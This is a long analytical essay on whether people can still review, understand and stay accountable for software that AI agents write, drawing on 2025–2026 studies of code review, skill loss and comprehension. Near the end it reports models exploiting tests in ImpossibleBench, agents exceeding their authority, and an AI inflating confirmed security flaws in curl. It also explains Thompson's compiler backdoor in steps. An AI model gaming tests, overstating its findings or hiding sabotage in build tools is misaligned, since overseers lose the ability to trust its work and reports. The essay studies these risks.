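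Two recent papers reject Naur's claim that the theory of a program has to stay in people's heads. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written prose can convey it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that it should be in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it, because agents remember nothing between sessions. Both proposals work only if somebody has written the knowledge down. For example, a project's history may record that an engineer changed a limit to 30 days but omit the phone call that made the change necessary.

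Goedecke still worries that agents have to rebuild their theory every session. He rejects about 80% of what his agents produce after a quick look and half of the rest after careful review, so about a tenth ends up in a pull request. These are one programmer's estimates, and newer models may do better. He expects the next big advance to be agents that can keep a theory for weeks, perhaps by updating their own weights (the numbers set during training) or by using much longer contexts.

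Dave concludes from Naur's argument that agents can't gain this capability, while Goedecke concludes only that it will take them longer. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by repeating the compiler case with agents. The agents would make several years' worth of extensions to a well-designed program, and its original designers would judge each one without knowing who had made it. If the agents' changes fitted the design as often as those of people who knew the program well, Naur's limit would not apply to agents.

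### Understanding as a condition of ownership

In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) argues that the owners of software can't be responsible for it unless they understand it well enough to work out what it will do and repair it when the AI fails. He adds that the AI can't answer for the software in their place, since fines and prison have no effect on an AI. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, similarly holds that agents can write and review code but don't take on responsibility for the outcome.

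Ewerlöf allows exceptions for personal tools, proofs of concept and throwaway automation, where nobody strictly has to read the code because mistakes do little harm. He also exempts AI used as a weapon, where the attacker wants the harm. He does not exempt health care, finance or aviation. He thinks the time people should spend understanding code depends on how many users a failure would reach, whether it would spread to other systems, how well the company can contain it, and how soon anyone would notice.

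This concession weakens his conclusion considerably. If the shop can confine a faulty change to 1% of customers for ten minutes, its engineers don't need to understand that change as well as one that reaches everybody. Better containment and monitoring should let engineers delegate more to AI, even in finance.

Engineers are also responsible for plenty of software they only partly understand. Goedecke observes that every mental model leaves out detail, and that people who know their own code well may know little about the operating system or the machine instructions beneath it. But other people understand the operating system and can repair it, and there might be no such people if AI had written and maintained every layer.

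Ewerlöf thinks models are worse at code than their reputation suggests, but his argument about ownership would apply to an excellent AI too. It is a case against delegation wherever mistakes have serious consequences. StrongDM's unread code shows that a team can work without understanding its software, but not that this is safe. Several years of incident records from banks or hospitals would be much better evidence. Ewerlöf would be wrong if they showed that code nobody had read failed no more often than comparable code that people understood, and took no longer to repair.

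### Work that a computer can't check

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's attempts, so it suits tasks where scoring is quick, inexpensive and hard to fool. A test for double charges can send two identical requests in the same millisecond and count the charges. Finding out whether a shop was right to keep payment numbers for 30 days might take six months of complaints, and the shop's customers and prices would change in the meantime. At that rate, the shop would get two results a year, while a computer repeating a one-minute test would get more than half a million.

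Ewerlöf thinks AI does well at code because programming tools report errors, and the model keeps trying until most of them are "solved or hidden". If a bad decision causes no error, the model gets no signal to correct it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. METR and Epoch found similar results. None of these tests can show that training causes the gap, because the agents may also have lacked background that an employee picks up at work. The tests also don't yet cover enough generations of models to show that the gap is growing.

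The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) answers this by proposing to pay people to record themselves doing the work, then train the next model on the recordings. Brooks noticed that builders of the rule-based systems of his day had to find experts who could explain why they did things, whereas a recording only requires the expert to do the work. But a recording shows what engineers decided, not whether they were right, and it misses much of what they were thinking. Recording someone who maintains a program for five years also takes five years, although companies could record many engineers at once and already have long histories of past changes.

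Another reply is that sceptics have a poor record. StrongDM's factory became public three months after the European consortium had called such automation unthinkable, and Brooks couldn't imagine general program generation. This record should make anyone who predicts a permanent limit less confident. Still, some of the biggest surprises, such as the scores on FrontierMath, came in fields where answers are easy to check, so they are weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

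Enthusiasts have also been wrong. Brooks noted in 1986 that people had been anticipating automatic programming for almost 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each raised hopes that people without engineering training would soon build their own software.

The limits of training on checkable tasks are a reason to expect AI to take longer to become capable, though nobody knows how much longer. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly on new models. The argument would fail if scores on those tests rose as fast as scores on checkable tasks for a year or two. If they barely moved while mathematics and coding scores kept climbing, it would be the strongest sceptical argument about capability.

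### Slow institutions and the choice to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They aren't predicting small effects, since the technologies they call "normal" include electricity and the internet.

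Institutions are sometimes slow to adopt new technology for good reason. A review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, including the risk of crime or child maltreatment, found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. When hospitals adopted a newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed two thirds of cases, though it had seemed accurate in its developer's tests.

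Their June 2026 essay applies this to software work, which they divide into deciding, executing and delivering. AI has shrunk the work of executing, and it will take over more of the decisions too. But once every company can delegate a decision, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Teams also have to answer for what they deliver. The engineer becomes something like a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting. Even if the technical barriers disappeared, they write, societies could choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy.

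The essay therefore predicts that delegation will be slow and recommends that people limit it. Evidence can refute the prediction, and companies could ignore the recommendation even if it is sound.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI for sepsis, yet 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions. This is good evidence that people start using AI quickly, but a doctor who asks it for a second opinion has delegated very little. The paper's more relevant point is that AI companies face little regulation and know the technology well, so slow institutions would do little to hold them back.

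Competition is a harder problem for the prediction that people will stay in charge, because the more work people still do, the more a company could gain over its rivals by giving that work to AI. On the earlier estimate, once agents write the code eight times as fast, everything else takes up about 96% of the time needed for a release. A company that halved the time spent on everything else by letting AI decide and approve more would release software almost twice as fast.

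Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate the objection that human control will cost too much. They answer that stories about agents deleting live databases spread because such carelessness is unusual, and that each story serves as a warning to other teams. That may be true, but the news would look much the same if carelessness were common and only the disasters were rare.

Theahura disputes the idea that people will keep moving on to harder decisions. If AI eventually matches every human ability, people won't be better at any of the harder decisions either. This would defeat that part of the prediction but not the recommendation, because a society can require a person's approval without believing that the person is the better judge.

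Even accurate job figures can't show who is in charge of software, because a company could keep all its engineers but stop asking them to approve releases. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers whether automation contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that employers may under-report.

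In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk from July, Narayanan defends the view "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is a step towards such a break, but not yet one. In November, he, Kapoor and Bommasani still held that human and organisational change would limit the speed of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities would.

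A more direct test for software is the share of releases at banks, hospitals and similar organisations that go live without a person's approval. If AI became good enough and that share then rose from almost nothing to a majority within two or three years, the prediction of slow delegation would be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want to be able to detect a rise in poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes work, and they call the lack of data on this one of the most critical gaps today.

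## Can human reviewers keep up with the amount of code AI writes?

A company can require a person's approval for every release and still lose control of its software if the reviewers don't have time to read the changes. AI has made writing code much faster, while people read code about as fast as before. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, recorded 1 billion commits (saved changes to a program) in 2025. During 2026 the rate reached about 275 million a week, according to its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, cited by the software company Dynatrace. That is 14 times the 2025 rate. Engineers who stop writing code may also lose the skill to judge it, but lack of time to read it would be a problem even if they kept that skill.

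### A team that reads 3,000 lines a day

Suppose five engineers review every change to the payment service. Each reads 300 lines an hour for two hours a day, so they review 3,000 lines a day. They can keep up if the company produces 2,500 lines a day. If output rises by 30%, to 3,250 lines, the backlog grows by 250 lines every working day. After 250 working days it reaches 62,500 lines, and a new change waits about 21 working days before anyone reads it.

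Delays become serious before output reaches 3,000 lines, because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers with nothing to read on Tuesday can't get ahead on Thursday's changes. The simplest queueing model assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary at random, and that the team works through the queue like one very fast reviewer. The average time from submission to approval, in working days, is then

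W = 1 / (C − A)

C is the number of changes the team can review in a day, and A is the number that arrive each day. If an average change has 100 lines, C is 30.

| Lines written per day | Share of capacity | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50% | 0.07 days |
| 2,500 | 83% | 0.2 days |
| 2,700 | 90% | 0.33 days |
| 2,850 | 95% | 0.67 days |
| 2,970 | 99% | 3.3 days |
| 3,250 | 108% | Grows without end |

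Going from 2,500 to 2,850 lines adds 14% to the work and more than triples the delay.

Changes that reviewers send back join the queue again. If reviewers return a share *r* of everything they read, and revised versions are returned just as often as new ones, each change needs 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) reviews on average. Raising *r* from 13% to 25% adds 16% to the reviewers' work even if the number of new changes stays the same. That alone would raise this team's load from 83% of capacity to 97%. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), AI helps an overloaded team keep up only if reviewing AI drafts and redoing work when errors slip through take less human time than doing the tasks by hand.

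The company's five reviewers could handle a 30% rise in output if each spent 36 more minutes a day reading. But if output rose eightfold, as lines of code did in one study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the company would need 40 reviewers.

### Firms that adopted coding agents

The best evidence from real companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The records cover code changes, calendars, AI tool use, and tasks in Jira, a program many teams use to list and assign work.

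The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts them in March and another in September. Between those months, the second firm is used to estimate what would have happened at the first without agents. If pull requests rise 30% at the first firm and 7% at the second, the method attributes the difference of 23 percentage points to agents. It combines many such comparisons.

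The comparison is fair only if the firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by amounts that have little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm may also tighten its approval rules when it brings in agents, and the method would then attribute the effects of the stricter rules to the agents as well.

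Chen and Stratton released versions of the paper in August and on 14 November. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes the November results. The table's August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
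| Recorded work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Jira tasks finished | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes also nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%.

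The biggest revision is to the estimate for finished work, measured in Jira tasks, which count as finished once the code is in use. In August, Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in finished tasks and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The November estimate is a rise of 13.7%. The five extra months included better models, and more of what agents write may now be reaching customers. But the set of firms also changed, so the newer models may not be the reason. Even on the November figures, finished work rose less than a third as much as lines of code.

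Chen and Stratton checked two other explanations in August. The first was that firms were finishing larger tasks, but they found no increase in task size using a model that predicts how long each task would take an engineer. The second was that firms used the extra speed to employ fewer people. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, though engineering jobs could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

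*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a separate study of GitHub developers, found the same pattern. AI tools raised the number of commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The paper attributes this pattern to human bottlenecks later in the process. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In the standard formula that uses this elasticity, if the two start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI work raises output by only 26%.

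### Poor drafts or too many of them

Reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms sent back nearly twice the share of changes that they had before, although the average pull request in the August data was no larger. If reviewers only had more changes to read, each would wait longer, but the share sent back would stay about the same. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair than people's did.

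The November labour figures support the same conclusion. Woodruff reports that firms moved people towards review, which raised reviewing labour by 43.4%, almost exactly as much as lines of code. A similar increase would let the payment team read about 4,300 lines a day when 3,600 were arriving. The team would be about as busy as before, and the formula gives a slightly shorter delay, but at the real firms approval took 56% longer.

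But even when a company has enough reviewing time on average, long queues can form for particular reviewers. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a company can't quickly find or train more of them. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer who had to wait for the only person allowed to approve changes on the project, a senior colleague who could look at the work about once a week.

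Stricter rules could also explain some of the returned changes. The junior engineer's company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-written commits caused outages. A demanding new approver may send back more changes even if the drafts are no worse.

Other evidence suggests that AI's drafts were somewhat worse, at least with the models of the time. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. That is a much smaller effect than a doubling of returned changes, though the measures differ.

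Poor drafts probably cause part of the delay, but nobody has separated their effect from the effects of stricter rules and too few reviewers. A company could do this by giving its reviewers AI and human versions of the same changes, unlabeled and under the same rules, and counting how many of each they send back. Better models will shorten the delays if poor drafts are the main cause, but faster models will lengthen them if the main cause is a shortage of people who know the code.

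### What engineers and their managers report

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents to a LeadDev survey named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen review become slower and 25% had seen it become faster. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey.

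Two thirds of the respondents also said that pull requests had grown, which conflicts with Chen and Stratton's August finding. The activity records are more reliable here, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was making them faster or slower. But the LeadDev survey is more recent, and its respondents may work at different kinds of companies.

The survey is more useful for judging how well reviewers understand what they approve, which activity records can't show. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

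A second survey questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it for Undo, which sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) reports that 79% saw no faster release cycles than before AI. Respondents estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

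In the same survey, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. This is weak evidence that AI-written code is riskier. Large companies have incidents regularly, and once AI writes much of their code, many of those incidents will involve AI-written code even if it is no worse than human-written code. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before their engineers fully understand it. Engineers didn't fully understand all human-written code either, and without a comparable figure for that code, we can't tell how much difference AI has made.

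### Volunteers who maintain open-source projects

Keeping up is harder for open-source maintainers, because most can't hire reviewers and anyone can send them a change. AI has cut the effort of sending a change to almost nothing, but it hasn't done the same for the effort of reviewing one.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in 2025. At first, projects that adopted it received many more pull requests, and their maintainers had more to review. Later, people's contributions declined, but the increase in pull requests from bots persisted. Maintainers handled human contributions faster than before but took longer on those from bots. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool made review more efficient but increased the total burden, because it led people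 and bots to send more code.

Some projects have responded by discouraging submissions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones. That reduces the incentive to send junk but also removes the reward for people who find real flaws.

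Even so, outsiders' AI-assisted contributions are often good enough to accept. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), people who had not previously owned any of a project's code sent 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests, only slightly more than their 61% share of those written without AI. When people and AI worked on a change together, maintainers merged up to 84.8% of changes from these outsiders, compared with about 73% from people who owned code. These figures are from January 2026 or earlier, and agents have since made it easier to send changes in bulk.

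### A working brake and the pressure to release it

Woodruff had argued that when output triples, review either takes over the whole job or becomes a "rubber stamp", and that the second happens on most teams. Chen and Stratton's November results changed Woodruff's mind. Review at the firms they studied slowed and drew more comments, and bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly. On this reading, the bottleneck shows that oversight works, because many more changes come in but only slightly more software reaches customers, and the difference is the faulty changes that reviewers caught.

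The evidence supports part of this. The share of returned changes doubled, which would be unlikely if reviewers approved everything. But some of the difference is time spent waiting for review, which doesn't improve the code. Bug reports are also an incomplete measure of harm, since the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff acknowledges this and adds that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

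Even effective human review can limit output so much that a company wants to remove it. Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level reached with slower review. The exact figures depend on their model, but any company that believes them has a strong reason to ask why review takes so long. Woodruff fears that managers will respond by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for quick merging. Either would shorten the measured time to approval as much as a real improvement in review would.

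Some researchers think companies should stop relying on human code review. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that coding agents are now capable enough to make it unnecessary. Whether he is right depends on how well automated checks can replace human reviewers.

Review can also weaken without any decision by management. In *Queue & AI*, a longer queue makes it harder to justify examining any one draft closely, because every extra minute delays everything behind it. An overloaded reviewer may therefore be sensible to check each change less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found signs of this among developers: 57% concentrate on certain concerns within a change and 38% are selective about which comments they make, while 34% set aside more time for review. Concentrating on what matters most is good practice, but it leaves the rest less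 closely examined.

Companies can instead reduce reviewers' workload. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) proposes holding agents to detailed specifications so that they produce less code with fewer defects. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, limiting the size of each change, and having authors check their agents' work before they submit it. These measures keep human review in place but give up some of the speed that companies bought agents for.

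### Changes that nobody reads

If reviewers were already falling behind, companies would be merging more changes unread. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools to software teams, showing a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. The essay attributes the rise to reviewers who couldn't keep pace rather than to a decision to stop reviewing. The figure is hard to interpret without a starting level, since it could mean a rise from 2% of changes to 2.6% or from 40% to 53%. If it refers to the number of unreviewed changes rather than their share, growth in the total number of changes could explain the whole rise.

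*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular open-source projects. Its published counts imply that about 39% had any recorded review, and that a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. Maintainers may have read some of the others without leaving a comment, so the share that went unread may be lower than these figures suggest. The figures also include pull requests that were never merged, so they don't show how much code was merged unread.

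Most companies still say that people review AI-generated code. In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all of it before merging, and an earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations require manual review of all such code. Authors are less thorough before they submit code for review. Only 48% of more than 1,100 developers told Sonar, which sells code-checking software, that they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. A reviewer who assumes the author has already checked a change will be wrong fairly often.

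Some companies deliberately release code that no person has reviewed. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk, low-impact changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must get human review until their record improves. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in showing that this works, but its policy is at least based on a record of defects. Few others could copy it yet, because only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach live systems, and 24% said theirs don't measure code review at all.

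## Can people judge software work they no longer do or fully understand?

Reviewers with unlimited time would still need to know what they were looking at. Pessimists argue that eventually they won't, and their argument has four premises:

1. Engineers who hand their work to AI lose the skills it required, and newcomers never gain them.
2. People understand code less well when they didn't write it.
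3. Judging software takes much the same skill and understanding as making it.
4. Nothing else, such as tests or a good record, can show people whether software is sound.

If all four are true, a person's approval becomes a formality no matter how many reviewers a company hires. There is good evidence that people understand less of the code they didn't write, but much weaker evidence that experienced engineers lose their skill.

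### The operator who only handles emergencies

The classic argument about lost skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails. That usually takes more skill than normal operation, but they have had less practice.

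Bainbridge thought operators could learn about a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results, and that they would struggle to recall knowledge they rarely used. They also need to know the plant's current state, so people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer woken at night because the payment service is refusing every charge doesn't have that time. If agents made the last six months of changes, the engineer may never have had a feel for the service.

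Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Software is probably at this stage now, since most senior engineers who review agents' work learned by writing code themselves.

Watching the machine is no easier, because people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that a company uses because human judgement isn't good enough, since the person watching has no sound basis for rejecting its decisions.

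Bainbridge's argument applies better to emergencies than to code review, where mistakes are easier to catch and undo than in running a chemical plant. A reviewer can hold a change for a week, try it on a copy of the service and ask why its author wrote it that way. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a software release is often simple and cheap to undo.

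### What programmers learn with AI's help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders learning. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave each person up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

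The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill anyone checking AI's code will need. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who used it only to write code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. These groups are very small, and because people chose their own approach, the seven may have been more eager to learn. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

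Students show a similar pattern. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three short programming tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, against 69% for those who could only search the web. But the ChatGPT group scored lower on recall questions about the tasks, with 41% against 53% at first and 39% against 52% two days later. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group probably learned less to begin with.

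These experiments support the claim about newcomers, at least over an hour or two, but they don't test whether experienced engineers lose what they already know. Engineers are getting less practice. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% of the professionals studied reported spending less time writing code. In another survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a problem, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish any measurable change in ability. An employer could check for such a change by testing its engineers' unaided debugging every year and comparing those who still write code with those who don't.

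### Finding errors in code that someone else wrote

Reviewers have always judged code written by other people. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much harder this is than judging one's own. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one small program by hand and one with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each program the participants had produced and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked them to find the errors.

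| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error | Share of reported errors that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 42 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds | 12.7% |

Using AI saved people about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds to their search for errors, though they missed more errors. People who took part in the work, even with AI doing much of it, had a large advantage over those who didn't. But a person who approves an agent's finished change is usually seeing the code for the first time, and people who were new to the code missed a third of the errors.

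The same is true of people who review a colleague's code, so the result doesn't show that AI's code is harder to judge. But the team could also ask the colleague to look for the error, and the colleague would probably find it faster. When an agent writes the code, the team may have no such person to ask.

The experiment probably exaggerates the author's advantage, though. Participants said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, working version. Memory would help less with a real mistake, because the author would remember the mistaken version.

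In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a variant of noughts and crosses, some with a coding agent that edited their files and others with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their program without the agent, the students who had used it started with better code but understood it less, and they did about as well as the others.

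Beginners using the agent submitted code as accurate as more skilled students' code, but understood less of it. A manager who saw only the finished programs wouldn't know which students could judge them.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) reports that GitHub's AI assistant Copilot improved 15 graduate students' work on an unfamiliar program of 3,818 lines, but not their understanding of it. The students used Copilot in the second half of the session, after spending time in the same code, which should have helped their scores.

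Tools designed to explain code can help people understand it better than ordinary chatbots do. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites an experiment in which 90.2% of answers about newly generated code were correct when short explanations were attached to it, compared with 65% with an ordinary chatbot. Ordinary chatbots can also add mental effort that people don't notice. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read code while pressing a button whenever a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated. With a chatbot available, the students responded 11.2% more slowly, a sign of higher mental load, but they didn't rate the work as harder.

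People seem to have some sense of how well they understand code. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, those who rated their understanding lower also took longer to find errors. But people don't always study code they know they don't understand. One developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when a bug appears, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it".

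### Ken Thompson's compiler

Engineers could understand every line of source code they read and still approve dangerous software, because the code doesn't show what the tools that turn it into a running program will add. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, demonstrated this in three steps in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

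He starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can contain any amount of extra material.

The next step uses the compiler for the programming language C, which is itself written in C, so each version translates the source code of the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the "vertical tab" character. The programmer writes once in the source that the symbol means character number 11, and compiles it. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The source no longer contains the number, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

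Thompson then combines the two ideas. He alters the compiler so that when it translates the Unix login program, it adds a password known only to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second alteration that reinserts both whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. He compiles the altered source once, then deletes both alterations from it. The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but any login program translated by this compiler, or by a later one built with it, still accepts his password.

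Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. He carried out the attack inside his organisation, according to the personal notes *Trusting Trust*. Someone caught it because a mistake made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself.

Agents can maintain the payment service and also the compiler, test runner and monitoring system. A person who reads the payment code then depends on AI-maintained tools both to build the program and to report whether it works. Even without sabotage, a bug that made the test runner count skipped tests as passed would mislead every reviewer who relied on the results. Thompson's lecture shows that someone could hide sabotage in tools like these, but it isn't evidence that any AI has done so.

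A note in an annotated edition of *Reflections on Trusting Trust* points to a PhD dissertation that describes a defence against Thompson's attack. In outline, an engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source, the final product should be bit-for-bit identical to it. This works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden change. A company that let one AI model maintain both compilers would lose much of the independence the comparison relies on.

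### When checking is easier than making

People can judge some software work done by an AI far more capable than they are, because the work is easier to check than to do. Anyone can see whether a program has sorted a list, just as a finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve.

One failed test proves a program wrong, but people can't run enough tests to prove it right. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Someone therefore has to choose which few cases to test, and that takes much of the same skill as writing the function.

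A reviewer must also know what the right answer would be. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a faulty leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that depended on specialist knowledge missing from the code, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, and in all five runs the AI reviewer raised a different concern and declared the code correct. The test was small, but a human reviewer who had never worked in that field would presumably have the same trouble.

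People could ask other AI systems to help them judge. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), one AI reviewer found the flaw in 78.1% of 265 faulty changes, and at least one of the reviewers found it in 91.3%. But this help doesn't necessarily improve people's own judgement. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

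Somebody also has to judge the AI's findings. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl, the file-transfer program, in May 2026, it reported five security flaws as confirmed. The maintainers reviewed them and found that only one was real, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). They could tell because they knew curl well.

Automated tests do part of this work, but code can pass a test without solving the problem. Suppose the test for double charges sends the same payment twice in a row. A service that remembered only the latest payment number would pass, but it would charge a customer twice whenever another customer's payment arrived between the original and the repeat. Balepur and colleagues warn about this problem and cite *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that measures how readily models exploit tests. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions,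 and leading models often did. *Vibe Coding* reports that when AI also writes the tests, they can pass and still catch fewer faults than tests written by people.

Someone who judges only the finished change could also miss misbehaviour by the agent that made it, even when the change itself is good. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes models that exceeded their authority while pursuing assigned tasks, and Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving.

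### Compilers, aircraft and medicines

People already rely on many things they don't inspect. Programmers rarely read what a compiler produces, and airline passengers don't examine the wings. Medicines are the best counterexample to the pessimists' argument, because they show that people can sometimes judge a thing without understanding it. Even experts don't fully understand how some drugs work, but a randomised trial can still show that such a drug does more good than harm.

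Each of these technologies has earned trust through particular arrangements, and coding agents have few of them so far.

| What supports the trust | Example | Do coding agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | A drug's formula | No: every change is new, and developers replace models within months |
| A precise standard | A programming language's definition | Only for well-specified tasks |
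| Independent tests before use | Drug trials, aircraft certification | Partly: METR and others test some models, but not each company's use of them |
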